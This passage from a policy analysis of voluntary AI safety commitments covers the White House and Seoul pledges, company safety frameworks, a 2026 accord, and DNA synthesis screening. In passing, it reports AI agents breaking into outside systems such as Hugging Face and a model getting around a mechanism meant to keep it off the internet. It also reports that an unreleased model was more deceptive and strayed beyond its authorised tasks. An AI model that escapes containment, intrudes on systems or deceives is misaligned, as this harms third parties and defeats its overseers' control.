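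The investigation gave the public a detailed account of how the agents behaved, much of it unflattering to OpenAI. But METR had no certificate to withdraw, and no insurer or regulator was waiting for its findings. It also needs companies to invite it back. Wijk and colleagues admit that worry about discouraging companies from bringing in outsiders affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. INPO's inspectors also depend on the industry for funding, but a power company that disliked their report would still have to let them in two years later or explain its refusal to its insurer.

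## What AI companies have promised and what they have done

Since 2023 the leading AI companies have signed three main sets of joint promises, two at the White House and one at a summit in Seoul. None carries a penalty for breaking it, so a company that keeps them does so for its reputation, to avoid a law or a lawsuit, or because its managers believe in them. Researchers have examined the oldest set in detail, but there is less evidence on the other two.

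### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 the Biden administration secured eight commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In September the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced a second group of companies that included IBM, Nvidia and Palantir. Apple signed in July 2024.

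The companies promised to:

1. test their models for dangers such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, using both staff and outsiders who try to make the model misbehave (known as red-teaming);
2. share information about risks with governments and one another;
3. protect the weights of unreleased models, which are the numbers a model learns in training and which a thief could use to run it;
4. reward outsiders who report flaws;
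5. develop ways to identify AI-generated sound and images;
6. publish reports on what their models can do, where they fail and what risks they pose;
7. study risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
8. apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change, and help students, workers and citizens to adapt.

Most of these promises concern products. The companies promised testing to make products safe before public release, so the promise may not cover a model that only their own staff use. The promise about weights applies most to internal work, because it covers models that nobody outside the company has seen.

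The July promises about models also applied only to those more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4. A company behind its rivals could therefore release a new model that the promises did not cover. For the September group, the White House changed the test to whether a model was more powerful than the company's own best.

The companies said they would keep the commitments until regulations on the same subjects took effect. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the administration was already preparing an executive order and wanted bipartisan legislation. A law therefore looked possible but hard to pass, and Maxwell and his co-authors would expect companies to restrain themselves under those conditions. However, the administration did not arrange any monitoring, and the text did not specify consequences for breaking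 the commitments.

### What Wang and colleagues found

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories. The promises were loosely worded, so they first split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken word for word from the text. The promise about risks to society, for example, became four questions about whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children.

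For each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator, the researchers looked for documents that the company itself had published by the end of 2024. They began with policies, technical reports and blog posts, then used an AI search tool to find others, which they read themselves. A company scored 1 if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry association, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. They are among the largest AI companies and can afford staff to write such documents. Membership probably also earned them points, since two of the indicators concern a forum for sharing information.

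On six of the eight commitments, at least one company received full marks, so most of the promises were specific enough for a willing company to document. Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, with an average of 17%. Each of the 16 companies was scored on three indicators, so that average corresponds to only eight positive scores out of 48. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned those eight between them, and the other 11 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

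The scores depend on public evidence, so companies get no credit for measures they don't disclose. A company that kept its weights on isolated machines, gave very few employees access and watched for insiders who might steal them would score zero out of three if it told nobody. Only the sixth commitment obliged companies to publish anything, and they have an obvious reason to keep their defences secret, since the details could help thieves. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and also point out that some signatories largely do not develop models, so the promise about weights hardly applied to them. The 17% is therefore poor evidence that most companies left their models unprotected.

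The scores could also be too generous. The researchers used no press reports or leaks, so a company that published a good policy and then ignored it would get full credit. The scores don't show whether the commitments changed what companies did, since OpenAI might have tested its models and published the results even if it had made no commitments to the White House.

The study is a good measure of how much the public could find out, which was about half on average. Wang and colleagues suggest that each company publish a report, for example six months after signing, listing what it has done about each commitment.

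### The Seoul commitments and company safety frameworks

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies signed at first and four more joined later. The group was more international than the White House one and included Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu from China.

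Each company's main promise was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. A few companies already had one. Anthropic had published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December, so the governments were asking the rest of the industry to do what some of its leaders were already doing.

A framework usually works in four steps. The company picks the dangers it considers most serious, typically biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that can speed up AI research. For each one it sets a threshold, such as the ability to help a person with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. It then tests its models at set points to see whether they are near the threshold. If a model reaches it, the company must apply the safeguards listed in the framework before going further.

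Anthropic went through these steps in May 2025 with its model Claude Opus 4. The company could not rule out that the model had passed its threshold for biological and chemical weapons, so it released the model with stronger security for the weights and filters against dangerous questions. These safeguards cost money and annoyed some legitimate users.

The Seoul text covers more of a company's research than the White House commitments did. Signatories agreed to assess risks before releasing a model and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risk below their own threshold. Similarly, OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards before release for models with "High" capabilities and during development for those with "Critical" capabilities.

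Each company chooses its own thresholds, runs or commissions the tests, and decides what the results mean. It can also rewrite the framework, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. In Abbott and Snidal's terms, the company monitors itself and judges its own compliance, and nobody imposes sanctions. The Seoul signatories agreed only to be open about how they carried out their promises, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets.

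### How far companies kept the Seoul promise

Publishing a framework is the easiest promise to check. METR keeps the most useful list, and by the end of 2025 it had found twelve companies with published frameworks, including all the largest American developers. All twelve had signed in Seoul, so 60% of the 20 signatories had published the frameworks they promised, at least ten months after the deadline. IBM, Mistral, Samsung and Zhipu were among the signatories missing from the list.

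A count of companies that have published frameworks includes those whose frameworks are weak. xAI published a draft in February 2025, just in time for the Paris summit, but it applied only to models that the company was not yet developing. xAI promised a revised version within three months, missed that deadline and published one in August.

It is harder still to tell whether companies follow their frameworks. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public, but it published information about the model's safety tests only some weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them. The commitments set no deadline for publishing test results, whereas the rule that medical editors apply to trial registration does set one. Both sides could therefore defend their reading, and no one had the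 authority to decide between them.

### Government review before release

A company's tests are more convincing if someone else repeats them. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let a US government institute test their models before release. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI reached a similar agreement with the Trump administration, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation leads the evaluations of the models' capabilities and security.

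A federal order of 2 June 2026 provided for voluntary review of models before release, and in early August the White House called in OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to settle how the government would handle frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the meeting produced a new voluntary framework. The public knows that the framework exists and who attended the meeting, but the government has not released the rules, and smaller AI companies are unhappy about this.

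It makes sense for the government to keep its test questions about biological weapons private. If they were published, developers could train their models to pass, and the questions might give criminals ideas. But the government could still publish a list of the models it had reviewed, with the date and outcome of each review. Without such a list, customers cannot tell a model that passed from one that was never reviewed, so companies have much less incentive to take part. Smaller developers also cannot prepare for rules they have not seen.

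Review before release also comes too late to address the risks of internal use. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, happened during an internal OpenAI test.

### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

That break-in and other incidents in which AI agents entered outside systems led to the latest American agreement. On 29 September 2026 President Trump met technology executives at the White House and afterwards posted a one-page document online, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" is just Trump's preferred term for AI.

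Trump signed the accord, along with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Zuckerberg said the company leaders had drafted the principles themselves. The companies wrote this text for a president who opposed legislation, whereas in 2023 they were responding to a government that wanted it.

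webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the wording. Each company promises "four layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls to monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, especially for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to prevent them from entering technical systems in unintended ways.
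2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and ensures that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who makes the same check.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone above and sees that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards, and accepted that it might one day make sense to turn the four steps into law.

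IANS's *Pichai backs White House AI safety accord* (2026) reports that Pichai compared the arrangement to the financial controls of large corporations. It closely resembles the system in a listed company, where managers set up controls over spending, internal auditors test them, an outside accounting firm examines the accounts, and an audit committee of the board oversees the process. But American law requires most of this, and a public body inspects the accounting firms, whereas under the Joint Commitment each company picks its own auditor and agrees the terms.

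The first layer covers more of a company's research than the White House commitments of 2023 because it includes training. The clause about entering systems in unintended ways describes what OpenAI's agents did in July, when the models involved were unreleased. The document is weaker than the Seoul text in that the companies agreed to fix problems, but not to set thresholds in advance or to stop developing a model they could not make safe. The four layers also contain no promise to publish what the auditors find.

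Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the signatories and the White House announced no means of enforcing the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would police one another because their businesses were at stake. He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that would pursue people who misuse AI, but not the Federal Trade Commission, which acts against companies that mislead consumers. He was also considering a committee of about ten people to watch the industry, but did not say what powers it would have.

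Companies can police one another only if they know what the others are doing. Unlike the nuclear operators in INPO, the signatories of the Joint Commitment did not agree to inspect one another or share the results. Nvidia supplies chips to its fellow signatories and could refuse to sell to a customer that breaks its promises, but none of the four layers obliges it to do so.

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Joint Commitment, 2026 |
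|---|---|---|---|
| Who led the drafting | The US government, with the companies | The British and South Korean governments, with the companies | The companies' leaders, by Zuckerberg's account |
| Companies | 16 by 2024 | 20, after later additions | 6 |
| Work inside the company | Security of unreleased models, and testing before release | Risk assessment before and during training, as appropriate | Monitoring during training, checked by auditors |
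| Duty to stop | None | Yes, if risk stays above the company's own threshold | None, only to fix problems |
| Duty to publish | Reports on models | A safety framework, and how the company applies it | None in the four layers |
| Penalty | None | None | None |

The companies have continued to sign such documents. In early December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI were among the companies that signed up to ten principles named after Dumfries House in Scotland, where King Charles III had hosted a meeting two months earlier. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that holds conferences on relations between Britain and the United States, drafted the principles, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. The foundation describes their purpose as "a human-centred approach to the development and application" of AI, but an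 auditor would have trouble testing whether a company had such an approach.

### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

The day before the White House meeting, news broke that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model does what its developers and users intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). According to the Wall Street Journal, GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive and had more difficulty staying within its authorised tasks.

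This is good evidence that a company can apply its own standard when doing so is expensive. OpenAI was competing with Anthropic and Google for customers and was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). No law required it to hold the model back. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC the next day that pacing the company's progress "includes sometimes not training a model" (quoted in NPR, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

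The timing makes it less clear why OpenAI did it. The company was still dealing with the Hugging Face break-in, which had led to a class-action lawsuit alleging that OpenAI had broken California's computer crime law. Another incident could have harmed it far more than a missed release. Waiting also turned out to do limited harm, since OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

OpenAI had behaved differently under less public scrutiny. On the day of the White House meeting, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. Duball adds that the executives had pressed for faster testing, which went ahead without adequate security checks. Unlike the decision about GPT-6.1 Astra, that failure concerned how the company ran its tests, and the public learned of it only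 from leaked emails.

The shelving is therefore better evidence about releases than about research. Anyone could check OpenAI's announcement that customers would not get the model, but outsiders could not check whether the company's own researchers had stopped using it.

### The case for the Joint Commitment

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers the accord a move towards a standard for self-regulation. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026) calls it "in many ways a positive step" but acknowledges that it leaves questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Zuckerberg described it more modestly as a start that the whole industry could agree on.

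Supporters of the accord can point out that it is hard to legislate for a technology that changes every few months. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that technological progress had already made the proposals in an earlier congressional report obsolete. The NIH's guidelines on recombinant DNA had the advantage of being easy to revise. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, thinks the accord balances regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety research.

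The small number of signatories also makes free riding less tempting. Four of them, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, were among the six highest scorers in the study by Wang and colleagues, so they have some record of documenting what they promise. The outside auditor adds to the 2023 commitments, which provided for outsiders to test models but not for anyone to check the company's controls.

### The case against it

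Critics doubt that promises can overcome competition. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, told NPR that the race between companies drives them to make unsafe decisions, and that these decisions harm the American people. He said that only strong legal liability, regulation and a change in that race could reduce the harm. After the hacking incidents, Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of trusting companies to police themselves, and expected the consequences of such failures to grow as models improve.

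Another complaint is that the accord mostly describes what companies already do. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that the signatories had already adopted several of the practices, and that these did not always work. OpenAI had an internal mechanism to keep the model behind the Hugging Face break-in off the internet, but the model got around it. When a company has to change very little to sign, outsiders can learn little from its signature about how careful it is.

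Medical editors and nuclear operators have both changed behaviour through voluntary rules, so Pascal's "only way" is too strong. But the signatories of the Joint Commitment face nothing like a journal's refusal to publish or an insurer's demands. The nearest precedent is Responsible Care after 2005, where researchers found no clear benefit from outside certification.

His point about who bears the damage is better supported, and Fudenberg and Koh's model of the AI race illustrates it. Trump's argument that the companies' businesses are at stake covers only the damage that the companies themselves bear. Lawsuits could make them bear more of it, and Anthropic warned investors in September that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". But the threat of lawsuits would exist without the accord.

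The Joint Commitment can be tested in more detail against the recommendations that Wang and colleagues drew from the 2023 commitments. They wanted future promises to be precise about what counts as success, but the Joint Commitment requires "robust" controls without defining the word. They also wanted promises tailored to each company's business. Nvidia, known mainly for its chips, signed the same commitment as the model developers. Finally, they wanted the public to be able to verify what companies had done. An independent audit could make that possible if the results were published, but the companies have not promised to publish them.

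Even some people who would profit from the audits think the third layer is too vague. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), Patrick Sullivan of the auditing firm A-LIGN argues that the accord needs rules for auditors, because otherwise careful firms could lose work to careless ones that charge less. His firm would benefit from rules that favour established auditors, but the problem is real, since a company that chooses its own auditor may prefer one that is cheap and easily satisfied. In 2025 a startup called AIUC published a framework for AI audits, with contributions from AI companies and more than 250 executives of large corporations. The signatories could adopt that framework or write their own.

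Amodei signed the accord but told reporters that the mechanism for dealing with the risks was "still under discussion". The companies could settle part of that mechanism without waiting for Congress by naming their auditors, publishing what each auditor may examine, and extending the audits to models that only their own staff use.

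## Competitors that do not join: DNA synthesis and AI

The six companies that signed the Joint Commitment compete with many that did not. An outsider doesn't have to follow the standard, so it can sell more cheaply or work faster, which gives members a reason to relax their rule. Companies that make DNA to order have faced this problem since 2009. AI companies face it too, and some now state in their safety frameworks what they may do if a rival is less careful.

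### How an outsider undercuts the members

In a competitive market, a company that stays out can take the members' customers, whereas in the simple model of joining and cheating it gained nothing. Suppose, using invented figures, that a member fills 100 orders, earns 10 on each before screening costs, and spends 4 on each for screening, so it makes 600. Then an outsider that doesn't screen offers the same product for 4 less. Some customers insist on a supplier that screens. The rest buy the cheapest product but stay with the member if prices are equal.

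| The member's response | Profit if 30 customers insist on screening | Profit if 80 insist |
|---|---|---|
| Keep screening at the old price | 180 | 480 |
| Keep screening and match the outsider's price | 200 | 200 |
| Stop screening and match the outsider's price | 420 | 120 |

With these figures, a member is better off if it stops screening when fewer than half its customers insist on it. Once one member stops, the others have another cheap competitor, and the group may weaken the rule for everyone to avoid losing members one at a time. The members can resist this pressure if screening becomes cheaper or more customers demand it. Attempts to protect DNA screening have relied on both lower costs and customer demand.

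### What the DNA suppliers promised

Biologists often buy DNA by sending a sequence to a company, which makes the molecule and mails it to them. A few sequences could help someone produce a dangerous virus or toxin. According to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), the issue attracted wide attention in 2006, when a Guardian reporter ordered a segment of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a London flat.

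Five suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009. They estimated that they had about 80% of the world's capacity, according to ATUM's *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*. Members promise to compare each gene a customer orders with a database of regulated pathogens and to check who the customer is. They also keep records and refuse any order unless satisfied that it is legitimate.

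The consortium had 23 members by 2022, but its share of the market does not seem to have grown. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, attributes only a majority of world capacity to the members. Both estimates are rough, and the first came from the companies. A supplier must show that it can screen orders when it joins, but EBRC notes that the consortium does not require a retest. In tests, even suppliers that screen have sometimes shipped orders they should have stopped.

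Comparing sequences by computer costs little. The larger expense is paying specialists, who have to examine each order the software flags and may need to question the customer. This work takes about as long for a cheap order as for an expensive one, so screening makes up a larger share of the price as DNA gets cheaper. If screening costs $5 per order, it adds 1% to an order worth $500 and 10% to one worth $50. Non-profit groups now offer free screening software, which helps small suppliers but does not replace the specialists.

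The consortium's members have nevertheless kept their rule for 17 years while competing with suppliers that have not joined. They can probably still afford the cost, and a supplier that sold DNA used in a biological attack might not survive the scandal. Also, many of the largest customers are universities and drug companies with their own reputations to protect.

### Getting customers to insist on screening

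In March 2024, scientists who use AI to design proteins published voluntary commitments. Their leaders included David Baker of the University of Washington, who shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry later that year. More than 90 scientists signed at first, and others followed. Among other things, they promised to buy DNA only from suppliers that show they meet the industry's screening standard.

The protein designers' pledge sensibly focuses on DNA orders. A protein designed on a computer cannot infect or poison anyone until a laboratory makes it, and the laboratory usually has to order the DNA that encodes it. The pledge is also easy for signatories to keep, because most of the best-known suppliers already screen orders. But nobody checks the signatories' orders, and a scientist who wants to avoid screening can decline to sign.

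A funder can reach many more customers. In April 2024 the Biden White House published its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Researchers with federal life sciences grants would have to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed the framework (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). The same condition applied to benchtop synthesisers, which laboratories can use to make their own DNA. A stricter stage, with a broader definition of dangerous sequences, was due in October 2026.

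In terms of the invented example, the rule would have moved every federally funded laboratory into the group of customers who insist on screening, but it did not cover companies or private laboratories that used their own money.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. His order also required a plan for research without federal funding, and ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) welcomed its call for legislative proposals within 180 days. The administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, said the government should enforce the funding condition and not rely on suppliers' own statements. But in September 2026 ASPR, the health department's preparedness agency, was still telling researchers that a replacement would come. For more than a year, suppliers had little idea what federal customers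 would have to require of them.

Bills to require screening have moved slowly. The Securing Gene Synthesis Act, introduced in 2023, did not pass. In early 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bipartisan bill that would direct the Commerce Department to write binding rules. In June, researchers, security experts and former White House officials used GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) to call again for mandatory screening. The European Commission proposed its own requirements in December 2025, as part of a wider law on biotechnology.

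AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* makes the commercial case for requiring screening by law. Companies that already screen would no longer lose business to those that do not, and a foreign supplier that refused to screen would lose access to the world's largest market. This is a good answer to undercutting if officials can identify DNA from suppliers that do not screen when it enters the country. Benchtop machines are harder to cover because the buyer needs no DNA supplier once the machine is installed, so the manufacturer has to build screening into the machine.

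### Safety frameworks that depend on rivals

An AI company that holds back a model risks losing more than a DNA synthesis company spends on screening an order, because a rival may take its customers, investors and best researchers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each allowed for this risk in their frameworks in different ways.

In the May 2025 version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised not to train more capable models if it could not give an existing one the security it needed. If a new model reached the same level of capability during training, the company would pause until the security was ready. But Anthropic added in a footnote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer was passing a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small.

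Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, is designed to address the problem of competitors that do not join. It now lists what the company will do regardless of its rivals separately from what the company thinks the whole industry should do. The first list includes keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, monitoring its internal AI development much more closely, and publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Anthropic declined to promise that it would follow the second list if its rivals did not.

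The 2026 policy still contains promises to delay in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

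In the most likely situation, which falls between these two, several companies are close together and at least one is careless or reveals too little for the others to judge. Anthropic has not promised to delay in that case. According to its list of changes, the company added in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, but any company can do that without a policy.

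Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), the company may reduce its safeguards in an area if it rigorously confirms that a rival has developed or released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company considers rivals' models whenever it decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, rather than through a separate procedure. It reasons that if similar models are already public and have few safeguards, releasing another probably adds little danger.

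| Framework | When rivals matter | What the company may do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and seriously endangers the world | Lower its required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Rivals are close and it cannot show that all of them are careful | Continue without meeting its own recommendations for the industry | Carry out its separate company plan and report on the risks |
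| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival develops or releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Reduce its safeguards in that area | Announce the change, avoid a meaningful increase in overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | Similar public models have few safeguards | Count this in favour of releasing its own model | Judge the remaining risk acceptable |

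OpenAI's conditions are the most demanding, because the company has to announce the change and stay more protective than the rival that prompted it. Fortune (2025) reported that critics still objected to the clause when it appeared. One weakness is that the minimum depends on the rival's safeguards. If the rival has almost none, OpenAI could cut its own a long way and still be more protective, and only its judgement about overall risk would stop it. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

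### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

In a post accompanying the February revision, Anthropic (2026) said that parts of the old policy had not worked. Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that it was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it finished.

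Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but the American government had not. Finally, some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone. A RAND report had concluded that protecting model weights against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic said it could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

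Uncertain tests are a reason to improve the tests or set a more cautious threshold, but they do not by themselves justify dropping a promise to pause. Anthropic's stronger argument is that if a careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses the ability to study the most advanced models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that one executive told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". However, Anthropic acknowledged in the new policy that this situation had not yet arisen when it gave up the promise.

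GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, identifies another problem with the old promise. A company that must stop when a model reaches a threshold has an incentive not to declare that the model has reached it. A less drastic rule might therefore produce more honest reports. Anthropic's new reports could test this, especially since a trust that helps oversee the company gained the power in April to approve the reports' outside reviewers.

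### The critics' case

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, thinks little of substance remains. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, posted under the name thezvi, he objects that the company promises to make a good argument for safety and then decides for itself whether the argument is good. A commenter on the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* complained that Anthropic employees had never described the old policy as depending on what other companies did. The footnote shows that the policy did partly depend on this, but few people would expect the main exception to a safety promise to be in a footnote.

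The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes how a company that loosens its commitments can develop faster, which gives its rivals a reason to loosen theirs. Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, said on resigning from Anthropic in September that the two companies cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety.

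The broadest attack came on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the Center for AI Safety, accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also says that Anthropic has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and ends by calling it "not a safe AI company". The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Guillaume Verdon, who wants faster AI development. More than 1,000 people had signed within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*.

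Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, reports that the organisers cited the February revision. Anthropic published the new text with a long explanation of what had failed, so "quietly" is a poor description of the change, but "weakened" is accurate on pausing. The company's answer on this point, given in the February explanation, is in effect that a pause by Anthropic alone could make the world less safe. The explanation does not address the charge that the company used its reputation for safety to attract investors.

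### Developers outside the agreements

The argument about rivals depends on who they are. None of the twelve developers in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* is Chinese. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, which make some of the most capable models with downloadable weights, did not sign the Seoul commitments. In December 2024, however, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed domestic safety commitments covering testing and transparency.

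Whether a company has signed an agreement is a poor guide to how careful it is. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to three companies. DeepSeek had stayed out of the Seoul commitments, Mistral had signed them without publishing a framework, and xAI had signed them and published one. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and its chair, Max Tegmark, signed the statement against Anthropic. But the institute also graded the companies that take part in these agreements.

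Mistral objected that the grading penalised open models. In a statement quoted in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), it argued that its customers could build the controls they needed, and that letting a few companies decide in secret what is safe was itself a risk. Both points have some force for a bank or a hospital, but they do not address misuse, because a criminal who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot take the model back. A benchtop DNA synthesiser poses a similar problem, though a model can be copied for almost nothing.

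Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had lagged the best American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023. The best downloadable models, most of them Chinese, were still some months behind in December. A company with the best model could therefore delay a release for a few weeks without losing its lead over these developers, but not for a year. The other leading American companies would overtake it much sooner.

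### Whether a company should act alone

The case against a company adopting standards alone is strongest when the risk is misuse. Someone who wants dangerous DNA can look for a supplier that does not screen, and someone who wants help with a weapon can choose the model with the weakest safeguards. A company's safeguards make misuse harder only while its product is better than those of less careful rivals. Once a rival catches up, the safeguards mainly inconvenience the company's own customers.

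Accidents are different because each company creates its own risk. Suppose two developers each have a 2% chance per year of losing control of a model, and one takes precautions that reduce its chance to 0.5%. The chance of at least one such accident falls from about 4% to 2.5%, even if the other company changes nothing. Google DeepMind's framework partly reflects this difference. It lists what rivals' models can already do as a consideration when assessing misuse, but not when assessing models that could automate AI research. In both cases, however, the company compares its security with that of similar models.

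A unilateral standard can also set an example. Anthropic points out that rivals soon adopted frameworks similar to its own, and that lawmakers in California, New York and the EU later required companies to publish such documents. DNA suppliers gave officials a working procedure to build on. These examples spread because they were fairly easy to follow. But in the two and a half years before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, no other company is known to have copied it without setting its own exceptions and thresholds.

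The time a careful company gains is useful only if somebody uses it. Seven months might be enough to repair vulnerable software before outsiders have a model that can attack it, but probably not to pass a law, judging by the years Congress has spent on DNA screening. A company acting alone can therefore justify cheap safeguards, precautions against its own accidents and short delays with a definite purpose, but a long pause would require its rivals to stop as well.

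Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors could help bring that about, since each company might hold back if it expected the others to do so. But Anthropic requires strong evidence about every competitor that has a highly capable model or soon will, so one secretive developer that catches up would release Anthropic from the promise.

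## What law adds: the FINRA model, AI statutes and competition law

A careful AI company could hold back for longer if its rivals had to do the same, and a government can sometimes make them. Governments can strengthen voluntary standards by threatening companies with a stricter law, requiring them to join the body that runs the standard, punishing those that falsely claim to follow it, or making the standard a legal duty. Governments can also hinder these standards through competition law, which limits what rivals may agree to do together, even for safety.

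The threat of a law works best when it is credible but hard to carry out, as Maxwell and his co-authors found for pollution. In 2026 the federal threat to AI companies was weak. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article by 李 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more. The threat from the states was stronger. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how they kept passing AI laws while the Trump administration was trying to remove regulation it considered burdensome.

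### FINRA and compulsory membership

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees American securities brokers. It is a private non-profit, funded by its members' fees, that writes rules, licenses brokers and monitors trading for manipulation (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026).

In 1938 Congress allowed brokers to form associations that would regulate their own members under the supervision of the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Membership was voluntary, but members could refuse outsiders the discounts they gave one another, so a broker that stayed out was at a disadvantage. In 1983 Congress required nearly every broker that deals with the public to join such an association. FINRA, which took over from the original association in 2007, has more than 3,000 member firms.

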